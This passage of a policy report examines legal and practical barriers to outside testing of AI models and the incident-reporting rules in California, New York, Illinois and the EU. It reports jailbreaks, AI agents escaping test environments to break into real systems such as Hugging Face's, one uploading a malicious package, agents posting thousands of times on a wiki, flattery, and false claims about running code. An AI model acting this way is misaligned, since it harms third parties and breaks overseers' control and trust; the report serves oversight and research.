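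CERT/CC offers a precedent, though its default of publishing after 45 days would be reckless for an unfixed jailbreak involving biological weapons. A clearinghouse could publish the date, severity and repair status on schedule and release the method only if specialists judged it safe. According to Carnegie Mellon University, recent US government initiatives have called for a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. That could persuade developers to take part where hacking risks are concerned, as government pressure apparently did when Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme. A cybersecurity clearinghouse would not help the user with the empty calendar. She could file a hazard report through FLARE-AI, but she would probably get a faster response by posting her screenshots.

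## What are outsiders unable or forbidden to test?

The user with the empty calendar needed only an account to test how often her chatbot made its false claim. Many other tests would break the developer's terms of service, and a few might break the law. Others are impossible because the developer withholds the necessary information or the whole model.

### Terms of service and suspended accounts

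Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what people may not do with the model. The developer can close the account of anyone who breaks this policy. A ban on generating hate speech is reasonable for ordinary customers. But the obvious way to test whether a model will write hate speech is to ask for some, so a researcher who does this breaks the same rule as a person who wants to post it.

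*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven companies. It found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. Enforcement varied, and OpenAI was often lax. Still, the researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often.

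"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" omits most details of the account suspensions it reports, to protect the people involved, so readers can check only one case. Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's 23 co-authors, had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish the work, and the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights could face legal action.

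The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes a second example, in which a team tested jailbreaks on several chatbots. The team left Baidu's Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts got the account suspended. It tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble. Companies evidently tolerate a lot of research that their terms forbid, but a researcher cannot know beforehand whether they will tolerate a particular project.

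Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues heard from peers that some people choose tamer subjects for this reason, or show sensitive results only to close contacts. These conversations left out anyone who had already given up on such research, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Few companies made it easy to contest a suspension. Only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement actions, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

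Even rules that welcome outside testing can work badly for AI. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure policy, which expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove a vulnerability exists. Someone who applied that rule to a suspected bias would stop long before collecting enough replies to prove it.

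### The safe harbour proposals

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who test a system in good faith. Several AI developers had safe harbours in early 2024, but these generally covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two broader promises covering research into any behaviour that a usage policy prohibits.

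- Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue or threaten researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that prohibited it. If somebody else sued them, the developer would make it known that they had acted in good faith.
- Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts that it had suspended by mistake. It could not refuse research merely because the results might hurt the company.

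Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical promise is harder to carry out, because the developer has to know which accounts belong to researchers. One method is to let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys, so the developer could trace misuse to it and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data. Advance approval scales well but lets a developer pick friendly partners. The other method is to review suspensions through an appeals process, which is open to everyone but helps researchers only after they have lost access.

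#### The risk that bad actors claim protection

Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people did, and that people would have to justify their actions afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would have no protection.

That is a good answer for the legal safe harbour. The developer could still sue a user who collected dangerous answers and never reported them, and that user was probably not worried about a civil lawsuit anyway. It is a weaker answer for the technical safe harbour, because the account has to stay open during the test and the user already has the answers by the time anybody reviews the conversations. The researchers accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty, and that some exemptions may need review in advance.

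The choice of method could depend on what is being tested. Advance approval makes sense for tests involving biological weapons and cyberattacks, where one impostor could do great damage. Appeals should be enough for tests of flattery, bias or invented facts, since an impostor gains almost nothing from them.

#### Who has adopted them

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. A summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute also names Cohere, which allowed "adversarial attacks" on its models if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. The limits of the protected research remained somewhat unclear at both companies.

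The bug bounty platform HackerOne tried to set a common standard in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), a company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls, so a small firm whose chatbot runs on OpenAI's model probably could not give permission on OpenAI's behalf.

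HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for ordinary software became widely used, but it is less clear whether companies have taken up the AI version. Neither SiliconANGLE nor CyberScoop named a company that had adopted it at launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, so researchers can check whether they are covered before they start testing. But the published commitments are mainly legal and do not mention keeping researchers' accounts open, which was the purpose of the technical safe harbour.

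### Legal risk in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under it, and companies can sue. The law is hard to apply to AI testers because the developer has given everyone access but forbidden certain uses.

The Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the act. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not count as good faith. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) adds that the department will also decline most cases that rest only on breaking contractual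 limits. This makes a prosecution for an ordinary jailbreak test unlikely.

The policy leaves two gaps. First, it has no effect on civil liability, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a developer could still sue. Second, it covers only security research, which the department defines as work that looks for a security flaw and uses what it learns mainly to promote security or safety. Testing whether a bank's chatbot leaks customers' data clearly fits, but testing whether it gives women worse advice about loans may not. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received any by January 2026.

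A newer question under the same law is whether an AI agent may use a person's account with that person's permission when the company forbids it. This arose in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, in which customers gave an AI agent their Amazon passwords although Amazon forbade it. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on security research, summarises a July analysis by the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who thought that an agent acting for the account holder should count as authorised, but that earlier rulings did not clearly settle the matter. A strict reading of the law would cause problems for researchers who have agents run thousands of tests through their accounts.

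#### The Copyright Office's decision of 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who leads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption protects good-faith security research. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics, several of whom had written the safe harbour paper, wanted the proposed exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too.

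In October 2024 the Register recommended refusing the petition, for reasons that mostly favour testers. She considered the research valuable and probably fair use of any copyrighted material. But the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that Section 1201 was unlikely to apply to it at all:

- Accounts: a researcher who opens a new account after a ban uses a valid login and does not break the login system. Hacking into a service would be different.
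- Rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user may send in a given time: these do not require a user to supply anything to gain access, and a researcher who waits between requests is complying with them.
- Safeguards: an almost endless variety of prompts pass through them, and a jailbreak prompt goes through the system in the same way as any other. They do not control access to a copyrighted work in the law's sense.

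The Register found that the real barrier was the companies' control of their services through their terms of service. An exemption would not have prevented any of the suspensions, and it might have done harm by implying that anyone without one was breaking the law.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but argued that using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would count as circumvention. The Register disagreed. The question matters to outsiders, who have used extracted prompts to investigate misbehaviour such as GPT-4o's flattery. A court could still side with NTIA, because the Register's conclusions do not bind judges and concerned only the evidence in front of her.

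The Hacking Policy Council called the Copyright Office's decision a partial win. Its analysis, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, says that researchers threatened under Section 1201 may now have grounds to dismiss the threats. It warns that breaking encryption to study a problem unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

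Supporters of the exemption had also argued that fear of the law discourages research, but they gave no specific example of a project dropped because of Section 1201. The Register was right to find that evidence thin, though stronger evidence is hard to get because researchers seldom publish accounts of studies they never began. The closest thing to a legal threat in the record was OpenAI's allegation, in its defence against a copyright lawsuit, that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT. The Register did not think this allegation was clearly linked to Section 1201.

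#### The round that opened in 2026

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, so security researchers should keep their protection until October 2030. The Office has sorted the new and contested petitions into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence.

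It is unclear whether any of the ten classes concerns AI research. The Copyright Office's overview does not list them. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but does not list every class. A new AI petition would need stronger evidence than the last one, because the Register invited researchers to petition again only if they could show that Section 1201 itself was stopping them.

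#### Claims that most safe harbours miss

A company can also sue over trade secrets or a broken contract. In July 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift Technology to take down research it had published in June on an iPhone flaw. Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for examining phones, alleged that the research came from a secret technique a former Magnet contractor had seen on the job. Paradigm Shift said the research was independent. *Policy Pulse* notes that existing safe harbours deal with anti-hacking laws and would not have prevented this order.

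A researcher who signed an NDA to join a private bounty or get deeper access faces more legal risk than an ordinary user who has only typed questions into a chatbot, because the developer has shown that user nothing secret. The legal safe harbour proposed in 2024 would help, since it would rule out "any legal action" by the developer against good-faith research.

Legislation meant to protect testers can be narrow too. Britain's proposed defence for security researchers would cover about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals, according to the same issue of *Policy Pulse*. Those covered would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability and could not use automated tools. These limits would make the defence almost useless for measuring a fault that appears once in a thousand replies.

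### What outsiders cannot see

Even researchers who are allowed to test a model may be unable to explain its behaviour, because they usually lack access to five things that the developer can examine.

| Missing item | What a finder cannot do without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Examine the model's internal activity, or run it without the developer's filters | OpenAI's staff could strengthen and weaken the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, but Betley and colleagues could not |
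| Full reasoning text | See the steps that led to an answer or a shortcut | Laurenzo had to judge how much Claude Code was reasoning after Anthropic stopped displaying the reasoning |
| Stable versions | Repeat a test on the same model | Outsiders cannot rerun the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 |
| Usage logs | Count how many other users met the fault, or find out when it began | The dates of the three changes to Claude Code came from Anthropic |
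| Exact system prompt | Tell a habit of the model from an instruction | xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on lines that included at least one it had not published |

Even a small restriction can greatly increase the number of replies a test requires. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. If researchers can see these probabilities, they can calculate the chance of a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. The academics who supported the copyright exemption complained that some companies had removed access to such data after offering it. Without it, researchers have to collect replies and count how often the one they are looking for appears. To estimate a probability *p* to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, they need about 1.96²(1 − *p*)/(0.2²*p*) replies. For a reply that appears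 once in a thousand times, that is about 96,000, and a rate limit could stretch the test over weeks.

A refusal is also hard to interpret from outside. A separate filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model, or the model may have declined because of its system prompt or its training. If only the filter stopped the request, the model still has the fault, which may appear in another product without the filter. The tester may not even know which model answered. When ChatGPT began switching models in September 2025, for example, it disclosed this only to users who asked.

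#### Retired and silently changed models

Outsiders cannot repeat a study to check its result if the version it tested is no longer available. Suppose one team finds that a chatbot invents sources in 8% of its answers, and six months later a second team finds 3%. The developer may have improved the model, edited the system prompt or added a filter, or the first team may have made a mistake. If the old version is still available, the second team can ask both versions the same questions and find out in a day whether the chatbot changed or the first team was wrong. Otherwise, neither the first team nor its critics can show whether the 8% figure was correct.

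A developer that has changed a model, for whatever reason, can dismiss an embarrassing finding by saying that the study concerns an old version. Outsiders cannot check whether the new version behaves differently for the reason the developer gives. Academic studies are especially easy to dismiss this way because review and publication can take longer than a model stays on sale. In the copyright proceeding, researchers reported that companies had retired models or made undocumented changes while tests were still running.

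Longpre and colleagues say that researchers need, among other things, continued access to a model that doesn't change. Keeping every old version online would be expensive and would leave known jailbreaks usable. A developer could instead store old versions privately and run outsiders' prompts on them when a result is disputed.

Researchers can avoid many of these limits by testing models whose weights anyone can download. They can keep a copy indefinitely, and no company can close their account. Much independent testing has used Meta's Llama models for this reason. But results from an open model do not always carry over to the products most people use. For example, emergent misalignment was weaker in an open model than in GPT-4o.

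### Researcher access programmes

Some developers offer selected researchers free or cheaper use of their models, and occasionally deeper access. Four of the seven companies in the 2024 comparison had such a programme: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere. Unsuccessful applicants often heard nothing back. Longpre and colleagues also report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances. They suggest that companies may have had too few staff to handle the applications, which would also explain the lack of replies.

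OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers. It vets applicants, then decides which tests to commission and whom to ask. CyberScoop reports that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. A specialist in chemistry or law can spot a bad answer in that time, but it is far too little to follow a model through a year of updates. OpenAI has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse.

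These programmes produce useful work, and a developer has good reason to check who gets a model with weaker safeguards. But checking also lets the company choose its critics. A researcher who hopes for another invitation may hesitate to publish harsh findings, and one who wants to study a subject the company dislikes may never get in. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments promises unusually close access, but only to four organisations it named. Longpre and colleagues proposed that an outside body, such as the US government's shared research resource for AI, help select participants. The developer would still control the system but would have less power to exclude people who might embarrass it.

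### Models the public cannot reach

Developers now keep some of their most capable models from the public because the models could help carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners, as it had Claude Mythos 5. *Policy Pulse* reported in September that Google had restricted Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to "trusted defenders". OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" on its own risk scale and planned to require vetting for access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. During testing, the model had found two previously unknown software vulnerabilities by itself.

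In July, Anthropic's models escaped from test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In response, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks, and also stopped some of its own tests. Afterwards, it required outsiders who test such models with reduced safeguards to use a more secure environment, with no internet connection by default.

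Developers have sound reasons for restricting models that can break into real systems. A tester's mistake could hurt people who never agreed to take part, and giving defenders access first lets them repair their software before attackers have the same tools. But these are poor reasons for keeping outsiders from testing the same models for flattery, fabrication or bias. For Mythos 5, the loss is partly offset because the public can use Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model. Researchers can look for these faults in Fable 5, but they can't use it to find out how the model acts with fewer safeguards.

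Outsiders' access also depends on how companies choose their partners. Google says it works with more than 650, including large security firms, but neither Google nor OpenAI had published its selection criteria by early September. *Policy Pulse* argues that private lists shut out independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Those volunteers can at least check what the models produce. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, checked five vulnerabilities identified by Mythos and found only one valid. Anthropic did not control that check, though five reports are too few to judge the model by.

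Deep access can reveal serious problems quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, many of them within hours. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card. The US government had OpenAI restrict the model to approved partners from 26 June 2026, so ordinary researchers could not start testing it until the public release on 9 July.

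Outsiders know least about models that have not been released. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. *Policy Pulse* recounts that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model without the usual safeguards, and that the models had got onto the internet. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 actions, so it could describe what the agent did on its systems, but it could not run the unreleased model again to see how often it would behave this way.

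Other companies' safeguards also hindered its investigators. Leading commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the records contained harmful code, so the investigators completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers.

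## What must developers report, and do the rules cover outsiders' findings?

The public learned whose agent had broken into Hugging Face only because OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. A legal duty to report could reveal such facts without relying on a developer's goodwill. California has had such a duty since January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027, and the EU has its own rules for the most advanced models. The state laws let outsiders send reports to officials but do not require the officials to read them, and few of the faults that outsiders have found would meet the legal thresholds.

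*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system. For outsiders who find a problem, the most important choices are who may submit a report, which incidents count, whether harm must already have occurred, and what happens after the report arrives.

### The three state laws

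The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

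- Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

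A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

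Only the deception category can apply before anyone has been harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, which got xAI's model to produce guidance on a chemical weapon, would therefore have been a critical safety incident only if somebody had used the guidance to cause harm.

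New York's RAISE Act has the same four categories, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has them too, and both laws give developers 72 hours to report. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

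#### Reports from the public

In California, both the public and developers can file reports confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A report must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Outsiders will often be unable to determine that last point.

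Under the law, the office "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the Illinois law use the same wording. A report from the public can therefore go unread, and none of these laws requires an acknowledgement or an answer.

In California, a large developer must let employees who manage the risk of critical incidents report serious dangers anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on its investigation. It also cannot use a contract to stop these employees from telling the authorities about such dangers. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from these protections. The protections also don't cover an outside tester who has signed an NDA.

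A finder with strong evidence of a critical incident may do better to send it to the developer, because that can start the legal deadline for reporting it. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A well-documented report from an outsider could give the developer enough to form that belief, and a developer that had read it could not easily delay by saying that its own investigation was unfinished. All three states also require developers, when they release a new model, to publish a way for people to contact them, but do not require them to reply.

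#### Secrecy and enforcement

The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests in any of the three states. Officials will publish yearly summaries of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These summaries cover incidents that officials have reviewed, so a report from a member of the public may be missing from the totals if no official opened it.

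The California Legislature justified this secrecy by saying the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but a weaker one for withholding the developer's name and the date after the danger has passed, since outsiders need both to check whether a company reported an incident they already know about.

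In California, only the attorney general can seek fines, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Illinois allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois law explicitly gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, so an outsider who finds a problem cannot sue a developer under it for failing to report.

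The states may eventually accept reports made under federal rules in place of reports under their own. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will designate federal requirements at least as strict as its own. New York would still require a copy of any federal incident report, but California's law does not.

#### Audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

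The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks and risk assessments, but the duty to report incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would probably examine incident reporting only where the developer's own framework deals with it. The law is not entirely consistent, because its clause on equivalent federal rules refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting". Audits that covered all incident reporting would be more useful to outsiders, since an auditor could then check whether the company had failed to report a serious finding it had received.

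### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes these providers as the small number of companies with the most advanced models. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's terms on incidents and outside testing are in the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters expected to concern about 5 to 15 companies.

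Companies that sign the code promise to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement and depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
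- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

These categories are much broader than those in the state laws. They include harm that a model caused indirectly, and the company must report an incident if it considers a causal link reasonably likely. While the incident is unresolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report analysing the cause within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

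If a developer learned on 1 March 2027 that it had lost control of a model and that this had caused a death, it would have to report by 4 March in New York and Illinois, by 11 March under the EU code and by 16 March in California.

The code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits keeps developers from acknowledging reports. The statement may ease that fear, though a voluntary code would not stop victims from suing.

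#### Outsiders' findings under the code

The EU code goes further than the state laws in requiring developers to look for problems that outsiders have found. To identify serious incidents, signatories must review sources such as media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents to the company or the authorities, by telling them about any direct reporting channels.

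Monitoring must continue for as long as the model is on the market. The code lists user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties and support for independent research as possible methods. Companies must consider the list but can choose among the methods, so a given developer may not offer a bounty. The code also concerns large-scale risks, so a signatory could ignore an isolated false claim about birthdays without breaking it.

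#### Access and protection for external evaluators

Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market. This includes the model's reasoning, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can skip this for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, who cannot be financially dependent on it or under its control.

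For evaluations before release, the code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, though it allows exceptions. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The code also provides much of what researchers asked for in the safe harbour proposals of 2024. A signatory may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing its model or publishing their findings, which should rule out both lawsuits and suspended accounts. In return, evaluators must not:

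- intentionally disrupt the service without permission
- intentionally access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law
- intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings to threaten anyone
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

That procedure cannot let the company delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. A working jailbreak for biological weapons would probably qualify. Some bounty NDAs let a company conceal that a jailbreak existed even after fixing it, which would be harder to justify under this exception.

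The protection probably does not cover everyone who tests a model. The code extends it to "the independent external evaluators" in a passage about people the company selected for access. An academic with an ordinary account could argue that the phrase includes any independent tester, but relying on that reading would be risky. Developers should state in their terms of service that the protection also applies to testers they did not select.

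### Ordinary misbehaviour and the thresholds

GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 came before these rules applied, and it would not have met any of the state thresholds even if GPT-4o had used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. Nobody had stolen the weights, and the model had not deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. The mental health crises that the New York Times found among ChatGPT users were separate cases, and even together they would not have met the requirement of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

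A family might argue that a death resulted from "loss of control" of the model, a phrase the California Legislature did not define. But the argument would be hard to win, because OpenAI was able to change GPT-4o's instructions and withdraw the update within days.

The EU code could have required a report if OpenAI had learned that the model was involved in a user's death or in serious harm to a user's mental health. The model's flattery alone would not have required one. A company might have little reason to suspect such harm until a relative, doctor or journalist pointed it out, so outsiders' reports matter a great deal.

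The table applies the rules to other cases as if they had been in force at the time and the developers had signed the EU code.

| Case | A critical incident under the state laws? | A serious incident under the EU code? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No | Only if linked to a death, serious harm to health or another listed harm |
| o3's false claims about running code | No | No, unless serious harm followed |
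| Grok's sexualised images of real people | No: the harm does not fit any category | Probably, as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights or as serious harm to health |
| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | No: no known harm | Probably not, though it could require a new risk assessment |
| Barton-Cooper's chemical weapon jailbreak | No, unless catastrophic harm followed | No, unless serious harm followed, though the company should consider it in its monitoring |

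Lawmakers have reason to set high thresholds, since a small office could not investigate every invented fact or flattering reply, and thousands of trivial reports could hide an urgent one. But the state laws also exclude jailbreaks with very dangerous results and faults that do moderate harm to a great many people. Outsiders depend largely on what developers choose to disclose about these.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

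Few developers regularly reported incidents before the state laws took effect. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University group did so. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information about an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has a section on identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally.

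#### OpenAI's agents on a dormant wiki

On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not told the public about the episode, and promised to publish within weeks a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

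None of the state laws would have required a report, because nothing suggests that the posts injured anyone or were an attempt to deceive OpenAI. The researchers could find the posts only because the agents had left them on a public site with an edit history. If the agents had written to a private system, its owner might have seen the messages without knowing where they came from.

OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company distinguished such incidents from its models' general properties. The distinction is useful because a developer can disclose in a system card that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions without reporting a recent incident in which it did so on someone else's website.

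A company's own reporting framework is more useful when it leaves the company less discretion. A rule to publish "significant" cases would let OpenAI decide which cases counted. It would be easier to check compliance with a rule to publish every case in which an agent acts on an outside system without permission. OpenAI could also make at least some of its promises enforceable by including them in its published framework on catastrophic risk, because under SB 53 a large developer can be fined for breaking that framework. A promise in a separate policy or a post on X would probably not be enforceable in this way.

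SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives some legal weight to what they publish voluntarily, but a company can usually avoid violating the ban by publishing nothing.

#### Anthropic's models in real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

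Outsiders could not have learned most of this on their own. The organisations affected might have noticed an intruder, and other programmers might have found the malicious package, but neither could have seen the models' instructions or reasoning. Without that information, no one can tell a model that was mistaken from one that ignored the warning signs. Anthropic decided which parts of it to publish and judged how serious the behaviour was. It deserves credit for calling its own models' conduct misaligned, but readers cannot check whether its records contain other cases.

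The state laws probably would not have required these disclosures either, because no deaths or injuries were known and Anthropic found no concealment. Under the EU code, a break-in could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers must report within five days.

The UK's AI Security Institute, not Anthropic, found the separate July case in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people. Both later published analyses, so readers could compare the two accounts. This is better than relying on the company alone, though readers had to wait about three months for the analyses. It also depends on the institute having access, which Anthropic can reduce. The EU code would not guarantee that access, because a developer could choose other evaluators.

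#### The European Commission's response

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

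Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research. The code supports a broader reading of the Act, since signatories promise to track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. The exemption may be easier to claim for OpenAI's unreleased model than for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had been supplying to selected organisations since June. If the Commission accepts that the exemption covers all testing, developers could avoid having to report some of their most serious incidents under EU rules.

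#### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know exactly what to check.

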